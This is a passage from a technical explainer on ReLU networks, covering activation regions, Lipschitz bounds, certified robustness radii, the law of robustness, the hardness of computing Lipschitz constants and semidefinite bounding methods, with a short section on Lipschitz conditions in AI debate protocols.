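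In *REALM*, Cheng, Na and Li (2026) group regions more aggressively. They train a network with one wide hidden layer to imitate a deep network, cluster the wide network's activation patterns, and fit a new linear model to each cluster. They use a separate linear classifier to explain why an input belongs to its cluster. The table gives their results on three datasets. For bike rentals and house prices, the score is the root-mean-square error, so lower is better. For forest types, it is the area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

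| Dataset | One linear model | REALM | Imitator | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 203.5 | 142.3 | 90.4 | 89.5 |
| House prices | 0.830 | 0.608 | 0.525 | 0.515 |
| Forest types | 0.937 | 0.963 | 0.991 | 0.995 |

REALM beat a single linear model on all three datasets. Imitating the deep network reduced accuracy only slightly, so most of the loss came from replacing the imitator's exact regions with clusters. For house prices, REALM needed 150 clusters even though the data had only eight input variables.

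REALM nearly matched the deep network on MNIST, and many of its image clusters were easy to recognise. It separated slanted handwritten 1s from upright ones and grouped photographs of dogs by pose. However, its image models are linear in features computed by a convolutional network, so their coefficients do not refer to pixels. REALM's explanations also describe REALM itself, which is a different function from the original network.

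Another way to find groups is to look for places where the output hardly changes. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) did this for language models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. They took the activation vectors of two prompts after the first layer, moved from one to the other in small steps, and ran the remaining layers at each step. For prompts with different meanings, the output typically stayed nearly constant, jumped once, then stayed nearly constant again. The jumps were sharper in larger models and after longer training, and did not appear in untrained models.

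In the smallest model, hundreds or thousands of the last layer's gates changed sign between the two ends, although the output jumped only once. Janiak and colleagues conclude that these stable regions are much larger than polytopes, but describe the evidence as indirect. They compared the gates only at the two ends, so the changes could have been spread along the whole path or concentrated at the jump. The second case would support Black and colleagues' prediction that dense boundaries separate different meanings.

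### What region density reveals about training

Counting regions near the data can show how a network changes during training, without interpreting any individual region. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (2024), Humayun and colleagues used this approach to study grokking, in which a network starts to do well on new data long after it has fitted its training data. They estimated the density of regions by counting how many unit boundaries cut a small neighbourhood of each data point, and compared this estimate with exact region counts.

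The density of regions around the data rose during training and later fell, as regions moved towards the decision boundary between classes. Adding randomly labelled examples delayed the rise, while adding more training data made the move towards the boundary happen sooner. Fewer regions near the data should make exact explanations more useful, because each explanation covers a larger neighbourhood.

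*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) offers an explanation for the late fall. Early in training, the weights of some networks stay close to their starting values, and the paper shows that when this happens in shallow networks, the density also changes little. Later, weight decay, a penalty on large weights, becomes more important. Under further assumptions about this phase, the paper derives an upper bound on the density that depends on the strength of the penalty. In its experiments, networks trained with stronger weight decay typically had lower density.

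Activation patterns can also help in choosing the strength of weight decay. *Regime Change Hypothesis* (2026) describes a method by Fernández-Hernández and colleagues that tracks how far the patterns of different examples diverge during training. Their measure correlates with overfitting and underfitting.

A network with more regions has not necessarily learned a more complex task. *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) counts affine pieces along straight lines through the input space and reports that trained networks use fewer of them as tasks become more complex. The density of regions also depends on the architecture. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, batch normalisation increased it on the same tasks. Density is therefore more informative for following one network through training than for comparing different architectures.

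## Why is a Lipschitz bound needed as well?

Every ReLU network has a finite global Lipschitz constant, because it has finitely many pieces, each with a fixed slope. But the architecture doesn't keep that constant small. An exact analysis of one piece gives its slope, but the slope of the next piece could be a thousand times greater. To extend conclusions from the inputs we have examined to the ones we haven't, we need a limit on the slope of every piece.

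If every piece's Jacobian has spectral norm at most L, the whole function is L-Lipschitz. A straight line between two inputs crosses only finitely many pieces, so the changes in output along it add up to at most L times its length.

The argument works only if the network is continuous. A function that is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones has slope 0 on both pieces but jumps at zero. For a local bound, the line segment between the two inputs must also stay inside the set where the slopes are known, which it always does if the set is convex.

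Ordinary training can increase the Lipschitz constant without limit. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2022) proves this for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = -1, the loss on an example is log(1 + e^(-y f(x))), where f(x) is the network's score. The loss is positive for every finite score, so it can approach zero only if the score grows in magnitude without limit. For example, a loss of 10^-6 requires a score of about 13.8 or -13.8, depending on the label. If two examples with opposite labels both have this loss and are a distance 2 apart, their scores differ by about 27.6, so the Lipschitz constant is at least about 13.8. Reducing the loss to 10^-12 raises this lower bound to about 27.6.

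### A spike that tests can miss

Three ReLU units are enough to hide a serious error. Consider

s(x) = (relu(x - c + w) - 2relu(x - c) + relu(x - c - w)) / w.

To the left of c - w, all three units are off and s is 0. Between c - w and c, only the first unit is on, so s rises with slope 1/w and reaches 1 at c. The second unit then changes the slope to -1/w, and s falls back to 0 at c + w, where the third unit makes the slope 0. So s is a spike of height 1 and half-width w.

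With w = 0.001 the slope is 1,000. If the spike lies entirely inside the interval from 0 to 1, it covers only 0.2% of that interval, so 100 random tests have an 82% chance of missing it. A grid of tests spaced 0.01 apart can miss it too. Measuring gradients at the test points doesn't help, because the gradient is exactly zero outside the spike.

A Lipschitz bound L rules out this spike whenever w is below 1/L. This remains true if the spike is added to a function that is affine near c. If that function has slope a there, the sum has a slope of magnitude |a| + 1/w on one side of the spike, which is at least as steep as the spike alone.

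With more inputs, an error need not be steep to escape testing. Take ten inputs between 0 and 1 and the bump

relu(1 - (|x1 - 0.5| + ... + |x10 - 0.5|) / 0.25),

which needs 21 hidden units, two for each absolute value and one for the outer ReLU. It also has height 1, but its gradient has length only about 12.6. It occupies less than a billionth of the cube, so a million random tests would have a chance of about 1 in 3,700 of finding it.

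### Extending tests to every input

With a Lipschitz bound, a test at one input also limits the outputs at nearby inputs. Suppose a safety rule forbids outputs below 0, the network has a Lipschitz bound of L = 10, and a test returns 0.5. Within a distance of 0.05 from the tested input, the output can change by at most 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, so it cannot fall below 0. If every allowed input lies within 0.05 of a tested input that returned at least 0.5, the network satisfies the rule for all allowed inputs.

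For inputs in the unit square, we can divide the square into a grid of smaller squares and test the centre of each. The farthest points from a centre are the corners, half a diagonal away. With 15 squares along each side, that distance is 0.047, so 225 tests are enough. In d dimensions a small cube of side s has a half-diagonal of s√d/2, and the number of tests for margin m is

(L√d / (2m))^d,

with the number in brackets rounded up before taking the power. For ten inputs this gives 32^10, or about 10^15 tests. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image it gives a number with more than 1,900 digits.

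However the tests are arranged, covering the unit cube in ten dimensions takes at least 4 trillion of them, because a ball of radius 0.05 fills only about 2.5 × 10^-13 of the cube. Lowering L helps far more than rearranging the tests. Halving it from 10 to 5 shrinks the grid for ten inputs by a factor of 1,024. Larger margins also help, because a test that returns 5 covers ten times the radius of one that returns 0.5. Still, covering a whole input space is realistic only with a few inputs, such as the state of a simple control system.

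### A safe radius around each input

Image classifiers have too many inputs for a grid, but the same reasoning can protect individual images. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, define the margin as the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. They prove that no change to the image shorter than

margin / (√2 L)

can alter the predicted class, where L bounds the Lipschitz constant of the function from the image to the whole list of scores.

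The √2 accounts for the worst case, in which the two scores move towards each other by equal amounts. If the list of scores moves by a distance of 1, "cat" can fall by 0.71 while "dog" rises by 0.71, which closes the gap by 1.41. For example, if the cat score is 5, the dog score is 2 and L = 10, the radius is 3/14.1, or about 0.21. If a network has a single score whose sign gives the class, the √2 isn't needed and the radius is |f(x)|/L. Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a version that bounds the layers before the last one, then uses the actual difference between the last layer's weights for the two classes. Once L is known, either certificate takes only one run of the network per image.

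A classifier's robustness cannot be judged from its Lipschitz constant alone. Béthune and colleagues point out that dividing all the scores by the Lipschitz constant L produces a network with constant 1 that makes the same predictions. The margins shrink by the same factor, so the certified radius does not change. For the same reason, the growth of the constant under cross-entropy training does not weaken the certificate if the margins grow by at least the same factor.

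To estimate how much of the true safe distance the certificate captures, Tsuzuku and colleagues compared four distances for an image classifier trained without any Lipschitz penalty. The first was the certified radius. For the second and third, they replaced the computed Lipschitz bound with the steepest gradient they could find, first anywhere and then near the image. The fourth was the size of the smallest change an attack found that altered the prediction. Each distance was larger than the one before, by estimated factors of 39.9, 1.13 and 1.82.

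The product of these ratios puts the attack's distance at about 82 times the certified radius. Almost all of this gap came from the loose bound on L, and little from using one global constant for every image. The steepest gradients found are lower bounds on the true constants, so the factor of 39.9 may overstate how loose the bound was. The attack may also have missed smaller successful changes, so 82 is an upper estimate of the true ratio. A tighter bound on L would enlarge the certified radii, and so would training that keeps L small relative to the margins.

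### Performance on new data

A small Lipschitz constant can also limit how much a network's accuracy falls on examples it has not seen. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, derived a widely used guarantee of this kind. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) gives a formula for it without the logarithmic factors. For any margin γ, the error rate on new data is, with high probability, at most

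(share of training examples with margin below γ) + (a constant) × B P R / (γ√n).

Here n is the number of training examples, B is an upper bound on the length of an input, and P is the product bound (the product of all the layers' spectral norms). R combines each layer's ratio of a larger matrix norm to the spectral norm, so it is at least 1.

The bound has to compare γ with P. Doubling the last layer's weights and biases doubles every margin without changing any prediction. If P were missing from the formula, we could make the second term as small as we liked by scaling up those weights and biases. But doubling them also doubles P, so the ratio of γ to P doesn't change.

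This guarantee usually proves nothing about an ordinary large network, because its bound on the error rate is above 1, and no error rate can exceed 1. Than's figures for ResNet18 give a product bound near 10^25, even after batch normalisation. With 50,000 training images, the second term would then be below 1 only if the margins were more than 10^22 times the length of the input.

Béthune and colleagues prove a different guarantee for networks whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. Such a network can give two points opposite labels, each with margin m, only if they are at least 2m apart. Only finitely many points with that spacing fit into a bounded space, which limits how many examples the network can label arbitrarily. The limit does not depend on the number of units, so a bigger network is no more likely to overfit by this measure. But the limit grows exponentially with the number of input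 dimensions, as does the number of tests in a grid.

That limit can be too high to matter. In one of their experiments, a network with Lipschitz constant at most 1 reached 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, which it could only have memorised. The constraint therefore doesn't prevent overfitting unless training also requires a large enough margin.

### The law of robustness

Fitting noisy labels exactly makes a small network steep. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider n examples with d inputs each and a model with p parameters. Let σ² be the noise level, the part of the labels' variance that the inputs cannot explain. If the model's mean squared error on the training data is at most σ² - ε, then with high probability its Lipschitz constant is at least of the order of

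(ε/σ) √(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors. About n parameters can be enough to fit n labels, but at that size the Lipschitz constant is at least of order √d. Keeping it constant as d grows takes about nd parameters.

The theorem has three assumptions:

- The noise level is positive.
- Changing the parameters changes the function at a limited rate, and no parameter is larger than some polynomial in n and d.
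- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that the output of any Lipschitz function stays close to its average for nearly all inputs. Gaussian inputs and points spread evenly over a sphere, scaled to a length of about 1, both qualify.

The main idea of the proof is to bound the chance that a model can fit random labels. Suppose each label is randomly 1 or -1, and fix one function f with Lipschitz constant L before seeing the data. By isoperimetry, the share of inputs where f equals 1 and the share where it equals -1 cannot both exceed about e^(-d/L²), so the chance that f fits all n labels is at most about e^(-nd/L²). For N such functions, the chance that any of them fits is at most N times as large. A model with p parameters behaves roughly like a list of N functions with log N close to p. A fit is therefore very unlikely unless p is at least about nd/L², or equivalently, L is at least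 about √(nd/p).

The bound is nearly the best possible under these assumptions. For typical points on a sphere, placing a smooth bump at each training example fits the labels with an O(1) Lipschitz constant and n(d + 1) parameters. The law doesn't apply to a model that stops training when its error reaches the noise level.

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with earlier experiments on MNIST, but warned that the comparison was highly speculative. Robust accuracy in those experiments jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. If the 60,000 images effectively vary in 15 to 150 dimensions, nd is between about 1 and 9 million. By the same reasoning, they estimated 10 to 100 billion parameters for ImageNet, when robustly trained networks had 0.1 to 1 billion. These estimates depend heavily on the guessed dimension, and the experiments measured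 accuracy under attack rather than the Lipschitz constant.

Bubeck and Sellke showed that the law of robustness can fail for three-layer networks if their weights can be arbitrarily large. For networks with one hidden layer, Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj had conjectured that the law holds without any limit on the weights. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved this up to a logarithmic factor for ReLU and every other piecewise affine activation.

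Shmalo's proof uses the kinks. At a typical point on one unit's boundary, all the other units are affine, so the jump in slope across the boundary comes from that unit alone. The slope of a function with Lipschitz constant L lies between -L and L in any direction, so it can jump by at most 2L. The spike reaches this limit at its peak, where its slope jumps from 1/w to -1/w. A Lipschitz bound therefore limits the size of every kink, however large the original weights are, and this makes the set of possible functions small enough for the counting argument. The method does not apply directly to smooth activations.

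*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops the isoperimetry assumption and proves a lower bound of order n^(1/d) on the Lipschitz constant for any distribution on a bounded set, whatever the number of parameters. When d is large, this is almost no restriction. For MNIST, with n = 60,000 images and d = 784 pixels, n^(1/d) is 1.01.

Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, shows that the original rate still holds for inputs with heavier tails if the model is small enough that Q ≤ 61n, where Q is roughly the number of parameters times a logarithm. For much larger models, the guaranteed lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is multiplied by an extra factor of order √(n/Q), which weakens it. Peter gives a distribution for which this loss does occur once Q exceeds about 268 million times n.

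The law also gives only a necessary condition. As Peter recounts, Bombari and colleagues found in 2023 that random-feature models, which train only their last layer, stay sensitive to input changes at every size, but that another type of model became robust at about nd parameters. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), Das and colleagues extended the law from squared error to common classification losses. None of these results implies that enlarging a network will make it less steep, so developers still have to compute a bound for the finished network.

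### Gradients and weights

A bound on how fast the output changes does not limit how fast the gradient changes. The function |x| has Lipschitz constant 1, but its gradient jumps from -1 to 1 at zero. This matters for any method that replaces a network with its tangent. At x = 0.01 the tangent to |x| is the line y = x, which gives -0.01 at x = -0.01, where the true value is 0.01. The error is 0.02, the same as the distance between the two inputs. Halving that distance quarters the error bound for a smooth function with bounded curvature, but only halves it across a kink.

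The Lipschitz constant also doesn't limit sensitivity to the weights. For example, f(x) = v relu(ux) with u = 100 and v = 0.01 equals x for positive x and 0 otherwise, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. But raising v by 0.01, to 0.02, changes the output at x = 1 from 1 to 2.

*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) explains how sensitivity to weight changes is related to sensitivity to input changes. A change to an early weight alters the output of its own layer, and the later layers pass that change on, so the effect on the final output depends on how strongly the later layers respond to their inputs. Bounds on the effect of weight changes are useful when engineers round weights to save memory or add noise to them to protect private training data.

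Training raises a further problem. Many convergence proofs for gradient descent assume that the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is Lipschitz. Katende (2025), in *Why Smooth Stability Assumptions Fail for ReLU Learning*, shows that this assumption fails for a single unit relu(wx + b) with squared loss. If x = 1 and the target is 1, the gradient is (0, 0) when the unit is off and close to (-1, -1) when it is barely on. Weights on either side of the boundary can be arbitrarily close together, so no finite constant bounds the gradient's rate of change. Training can still go well, but such proofs apply only while the weights stay within one activation region.

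### Following a learned model for many steps

Some systems feed a network's output back into it, so small errors can build up. If each step can magnify an error by a factor of L, then N steps can magnify it by L^N. In continuous time, the corresponding factor after time t is e^(Lt). At t = 1, this is about 2.7 for L = 1 and about 22,000 for L = 10.

This affects flow-matching models, which generate images and other data by moving random noise along a learned velocity field. In *Flow Matching under Noisy Latent Structure*, Hao and Ji (2026) study ReLU networks for this task and impose a Lipschitz bound on the velocity as a separate requirement. Without it, a velocity that is accurate on average may still produce samples far from the right distribution. The Lipschitz bound lets them turn a bound on the velocity error into a bound on the error of the generated distribution.

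*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) uses a Lipschitz constraint for a different purpose. Its planner steers a simulated robot around hazards, using a model of the world learned from recorded data. It starts from a rough plan, replaces the learned networks with their tangents along that plan, solves the simpler problem, and repeats from the improved plan. This works only if the tangents stay accurate over the distance the plan moves.

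Younger therefore needs a limit on curvature, which ReLU networks cannot provide. The planner's networks use MaxMin, an activation that takes numbers in pairs and returns the larger and smaller of each. MaxMin is piecewise affine too, so Younger smooths its kinks by replacing |t| with √(t² + δ²), with δ = 0.05. This function has slope below 1 for every δ, but its curvature at zero is 1/δ. The curvature of the whole network depends on δ and the layers' spectral norms. For three affine layers of norm 1, Younger's formula limits the tangent's error to about 28 times the square of the step, or 0.0028 for a step of 0.01.

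In tests, the constraint seemed to help the planner converge. In one navigation task, planning hit the limit of 40 iterations on 33% to 44% of steps without the constraint, and on 2% to 29% with a bound of 1.5 on each network. In another, the figures were 19% to 35% without it and 13% to 22% with it. Younger trained only one model for each task and bound, so some of the difference could be chance.

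The constraint did not make the robot safe. In the main comparison, 21% of episodes ended in a violation, compared with 25% for each of two planners that sample many random plans. This difference was not statistically significant. The planner enforces the safety rule on the learned model's predictions, which can be wrong. Most violations followed plans that the model had predicted to be unsafe, and the planner had no fallback for those cases.

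### What has to be Lipschitz in a debate

Newhouse and colleagues list AI safety protocols among the possible uses of Lipschitz networks and cite work on debate, in which two AI systems argue over an answer so that a human can judge it without checking all the work. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) assumes a Lipschitz condition, but it does not concern a neural network's inputs and outputs.

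The Lipschitz condition applies to the procedure that the debaters claim to have followed, such as a plan for reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Some steps need human judgement, such as deciding whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. People disagree on these questions, so each has some probability of a "yes". The procedure is K-Lipschitz if shifting each of these probabilities by at most q changes the probability of its final answer by at most Kq.

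A procedure that picks one judgement at random and returns it satisfies the condition with K = 1. A procedure that returns "yes" only if 100 separate judgements are all "yes" is much more sensitive. If each judgement has probability 0.99 of being "yes", the final probability of "yes" is 0.37. Raising each probability from 0.99 to 1 raises the final probability by 0.63, so K is at least 63.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues need the condition because one debater states the probability of each step, and the human raters can check it only approximately. Without the condition, small errors at T steps could add up to a wrong conclusion. K never needs to be larger than a multiple of T, but the number of human judgements grows with K², so the protocol saves work only if K is much smaller than √T. The constants are also large enough that the published version requires about 20 million judgements of the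 disputed step even when K = 1. The theorem therefore gives a growth rate rather than a practical number of judgements.

Later protocols add related restrictions. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) requires a stable way of splitting a question into smaller ones. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) shows how this requirement helps a debater find a lie. Suppose a claim is true if most published papers support it, and one debater says that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half support it, so at least a quarter of the papers she counted as supporting must be wrong. Her opponent can pick one of these papers at random and catch her with probability at least 1/4. If she had claimed 50 out of 99, a single error could overturn the result, and her opponent might have to check all 50. Under the paper's rules, she loses for relying on such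 a fragile argument.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses one AI system instead of two, and one version of its method requires the final answer to hold even if a small fraction of the judgements are wrong. A procedure can fail any of these conditions even if every network involved has a small Lipschitz constant, because the fragility comes from how the procedure combines the judgements.

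## How is the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network computed or bounded?

The Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is the largest value of

||W_L D_{L-1} W_{L-1} ... D_1 W_1||

over the activation patterns of its full-dimensional regions, where the 0/1 matrices D record which units are on. Computing one of these norms is quick. But there can be an enormous number of patterns, and it can be hard to tell which of them occur.

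The function g(x) = relu(x) - 2relu(x - 1/2), which is half the tent map, shows why it matters which activation patterns occur. Its slope is s_1 - 2s_2, where each switch s is 1 if its unit is on and 0 if it is off. If only the second unit were on, the slope would be -2, but this never happens because any x above 1/2 turns on the first unit too. The slopes that do occur are 0, 1 and -1, so the Lipschitz constant is 1. Taking the maximum absolute slope over all conceivable patterns would give 2, a valid but loose bound.

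### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing the Euclidean Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even with one hidden layer. A simple family of networks shows where the difficulty comes from. Let

f(x) = relu(a_1·x) + ... + relu(a_n·x).

The gradient of f is the sum of the vectors a_i whose units are on. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, show that the Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest sum that any subset of these vectors can form. We don't need to check whether some input turns on exactly the units in that subset, because f rises fast enough in the direction of the sum either way. If z is the longest sum and u is the unit vector in its direction, then f(u) is at least z·u, which is the length of z. Since f(0) = 0, f rises by at least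 the length of z over a distance of 1.

Finding the longest sum is NP-hard in general, because the MAX-CUT problem can be reduced to it. Given any graph, we can construct a network with one input per edge and one hidden unit per node. Each input has weight 1 to the unit at one end of its edge and weight -1 to the unit at the other end. These weights cancel when both units are on and contribute nothing when both are off, so the squared length of the gradient is the number of edges with exactly one end switched on. MAX-CUT is the problem of maximising this number. For a triangle the maximum is 2, so its network has Lipschitz constant √2.

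Li, Liu and You (2026) use the same encoding in *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* to study controllers that solve an optimisation problem at every step. They prove that even approximating the Lipschitz constant to within a factor of less than √(17/16), about 1.03, is NP-hard.

The network f is convex, so an efficient algorithm can find its minimum, but convexity doesn't make its steepest slope easy to find. Listing the regions of a network with n hidden units and d inputs takes time that grows roughly like n^d. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana prove, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, that the exponent of n has to grow with d if the slope is computed exactly. Approximating the slope to a fixed accuracy, such as 1%, avoids this growth. But they also show that improving the accuracy takes more time as d grows. If ε is the relative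 error, the running time cannot be a fixed power of 1/ε times a fixed power of the network's size times any function of d.

The difficulty also depends on how we measure distance. If we measure an input change by adding up the absolute changes in its coordinates, the Lipschitz constant of f is the largest absolute entry in any gradient. Froese and colleagues prove that this version of the problem takes polynomial time for input-convex networks, where we only have to add up each input's positive and negative weights separately and keep the total with the larger absolute value. If we measure an input change by its largest coordinate change instead, we can try each of the 2^d sign combinations for the gradient's entries, which is practical for ten inputs but not for a thousand. Froese and colleagues also prove that the exact problem is NP-hard under all of these measures for general networks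 with one hidden layer.

With two hidden layers, even a rough estimate is hard to guarantee. Jordan and Dimakis proved this for two of these measures of distance, the largest coordinate and the sum of coordinates. Assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a factor of N^(1-c) of the true constant, where N is the size of the network's description and c is any positive number. The satisfiability network described earlier is zero everywhere unless its formula has a solution, so even an algorithm that was always right only to within a factor of a million could solve the satisfiability problem by telling a constant of zero from a positive one.

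Computing the Lipschitz constant of a deep network can be hard even when the network has only one input. A one-input network with one hidden layer of n units has at most n + 1 slopes, which are easy to list. But composing n tent maps divides the input range into 2^n intervals, and Li and colleagues match each interval to one way of setting n true-or-false variables. They then build the network so that its Lipschitz constant depends on how many clauses of a formula can hold at once. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the constant to within a factor below 22/21.

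### Multiplying the norms of the layers

The simplest bound avoids patterns altogether. A product of matrices cannot stretch a vector by more than the product of their separate norms, and each D has norm at most 1 because it only keeps entries or deletes them. The Lipschitz constant is therefore at most

||W_L|| × ||W_{L-1}|| × ... × ||W_1||.

This is the product bound. It also holds for networks with convolutions, but each norm must then be the norm of the layer's whole linear map, as *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains.

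The matrix W of a convolution can be too large to store, so Scaman and Virmaux compute its norm with a version of the power method. The ordinary power method starts with a random vector v, replaces it with WᵀWv, rescales it to length 1 and repeats. The vector turns towards the direction that W stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux obtain WᵀWv as the gradient of ||Wv||²/2, which automatic differentiation can compute without storing W. The estimate ||Wv|| approaches the true norm from below, so a strict proof needs a margin for the remaining error.

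The product bound is exact for the three-unit network from the beginning, whose Lipschitz constant and product bound are both √2. But for |x| = relu(x) + relu(-x), the first layer's weights are (1, -1) and the second layer's are (1, 1). Each has norm √2, so the product bound is 2, while the true constant is 1. The first layer sends x to (x, -x), which is perpendicular to (1, 1), the direction that the second layer stretches most. The ReLUs then set one of the two entries to zero, which turns the vector only part of the way towards (1, 1).

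Such errors multiply with depth. The tent map's Lipschitz constant is 2, but its product bound is √40, or about 6.3. Ten tent maps composed have a Lipschitz constant of 2^10, or 1,024, but their product bound is 40^5, or 102,400,000, which is 100,000 times as large.

Scaman and Virmaux estimate how much misalignment between layers loosens the product bound. The bound can be exact only if the ReLUs turn the direction in which one layer's output is largest into the direction that the next layer stretches most. If the two directions are random unit vectors with many entries, turning ReLUs on or off can make their inner product at most the sum of its positive terms, which is about 1/π. When each matrix has one dominant direction, each ReLU layer therefore makes the product bound about π times too large. Five affine layers have four ReLU layers between them, so the factor is π^4, or about 97.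 Real layers are not independent, and their other directions matter too, so this is an idealised estimate of the possible improvement.

The SeqLip method takes some of this misalignment into account. It splits each weight matrix between the hidden layers on either side and finds the worst activation pattern for each hidden layer separately. With up to about 20 units per layer, it can try every pattern. For wider layers it uses a greedy search, which came within 1% of the best value wherever this could be checked. But the greedy search can miss the worst pattern and return too small a value, so it doesn't give a guaranteed upper bound.

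### Why the product bound is loose

*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the looseness of the product bound to four sources. It cites earlier experiments in which the bound was too large by factors of about 100 to more than 10^20.

One reason the product bound can be loose is that some units never switch on. For example, relu(-1000 relu(1000x)) is always zero because the input to its outer ReLU is never positive, but the product bound on its Lipschitz constant is a million.

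A second source is biases, which determine where units switch on and therefore whether their slopes add up or cancel. Kuang and colleagues give an example with an even number d of units, all with input weight 1 and with output weights that alternate between -1 and 1. If every bias is 1, the units cancel in pairs and the function is constant. If the biases alternate between 1 and -1, every pair has slope -1 between x = -1 and x = 1, so the Lipschitz constant is d/2. The product bound is d in both cases, so with 100 units it is 100, while the true constants are 0 and 50. Any bound that uses only the weights must be at least 50 in both cases.

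Poorly balanced matrices can also make the product bound loose, even without ReLUs. Suppose one layer multiplies two coordinates by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Together they leave every input unchanged, but the product bound is 100. Kuang and colleagues prove that when a chain of square matrices multiplies to the identity, the product bound is 1 only if each matrix stretches all directions equally.

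The remaining source is the freedom to rescale units. For any positive number c, relu(cz) = c relu(z). We can therefore divide a unit's incoming weights and bias by c and multiply its outgoing weights by c without changing the function. For example,

|x| = 100 relu(x/100) + relu(-x),

but the product bound of this version is about 100 instead of 2. Larger values of c make it as large as we like.

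We can also use rescaling to improve the bound. Kuang and colleagues tested this on a network that classifies MNIST digits, with two hidden layers of 100 units and at least 97% test accuracy. They compared the product bound with ECLipsE, a semidefinite method:

| Method | Lipschitz bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Product bound, original weights | 26.78 | not reported |
| Product bound, after optimising the scales | 21.94 | 31 s |
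| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 4 min 46 s |

Rescaling achieved 54% of ECLipsE's improvement in about a tenth of the time. The certified radius around an image is inversely proportional to the bound, so rescaling lengthens every radius by 22% and ECLipsE lengthens it by 50%. These results come from one small network whose true constant is unknown, so the bound of 17.88 may also be well above the true value. Kuang and colleagues add that the gap between the two methods almost disappears in some other cases, such as networks trained with an adaptive optimiser.

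Rescaling cannot remove the other sources of looseness. For a network with one input, one output and one hidden layer, the best rescaled product bound is the sum over hidden units of the absolute value of the incoming weight times the outgoing weight. For |x| this bound is still 2, although the Lipschitz constant is 1.

### Semidefinite bounds

The product bound treats each ReLU as if it could change its output by any amount up to the change in its input, in either direction. But a ReLU never decreases when its input increases. If its input changes by p and its output by q, then q lies between 0 and p, so

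q² ≤ pq.

This inequality is enough to find the exact constant of |x|. Let x change by p, and let q and r be the changes in relu(x) and relu(-x). Then q² ≤ pq and r² ≤ -pr. Adding these gives q² + r² ≤ p(q - r), and therefore

(q + r)² = 2(q² + r²) - (q - r)² ≤ 2p(q - r) - (q - r)² = p² - (q - r - p)² ≤ p².

The output changes by q + r, so it never changes by more than the input does.

LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, searches for proofs of this kind automatically. It multiplies each unit's inequality by a nonnegative number and adds them together. The aim is to choose these multipliers so that the sum implies a Lipschitz bound. For one hidden layer, with the multipliers on the diagonal of a matrix Λ, the condition is that

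| | Input changes | Hidden-unit changes |
|---|---|---|
| Input changes | I | -W_1ᵀΛ/2 |
| Hidden-unit changes | -ΛW_1/2 | Λ - F W_2ᵀW_2 |

is positive semidefinite, which means that its quadratic form is never negative. The Lipschitz constant is then at most 1/√F. Maximising F is a semidefinite program, a generalisation of linear programming for which reliable solvers exist. For deeper networks the matrix has one row of blocks for the input and one for each hidden layer, so the program quickly becomes expensive.

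ECLipsE, by Xu and Sivaranjani, works through the layers one at a time. It carries forward a matrix M that defines a way of measuring changes in the current layer's output, with M_0 = I at the input. At each layer it chooses multipliers Λ and sets

M_k = Λ_k - Λ_k W_k M_{k-1}⁻¹ W_kᵀ Λ_k / 4.

By the ReLU inequality, a change measured with M_k is never larger than the change that caused it, measured with M_{k-1}. Applying this at every layer shows that a change in the last hidden layer, measured with its own M, is never larger than the input change that caused it. For |x|, setting both multipliers to 2 gives a matrix M_1 whose entries are all 1. This equals W_2ᵀW_2, so F = 1 and the bound is again exact.

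ECLipsE's running time grows only linearly with depth, but its bound can be looser than LipSDP's because it chooses each layer's multipliers without using any weights beyond the next layer. Both methods can use a separate multiplier for each unit or save time by sharing one across a layer. Rescaling units doesn't change LipSDP's bound when each unit has its own multiplier, but it can loosen the bound when the units in a layer share one.

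Both methods ignore biases, so their bounds must also hold for every other choice of biases. For g(x) = relu(x) - 2relu(x - 1/2), moving the second unit's switching point to the left of zero would create an interval with slope -2. LipSDP therefore cannot give a bound below 2, and it does reach 2:

| Function | Product bound | Best rescaled product | LipSDP | True constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| relu(x) + relu(-x) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
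| relu(x) - 2relu(x - 1/2) | 3.16 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

### Exact search

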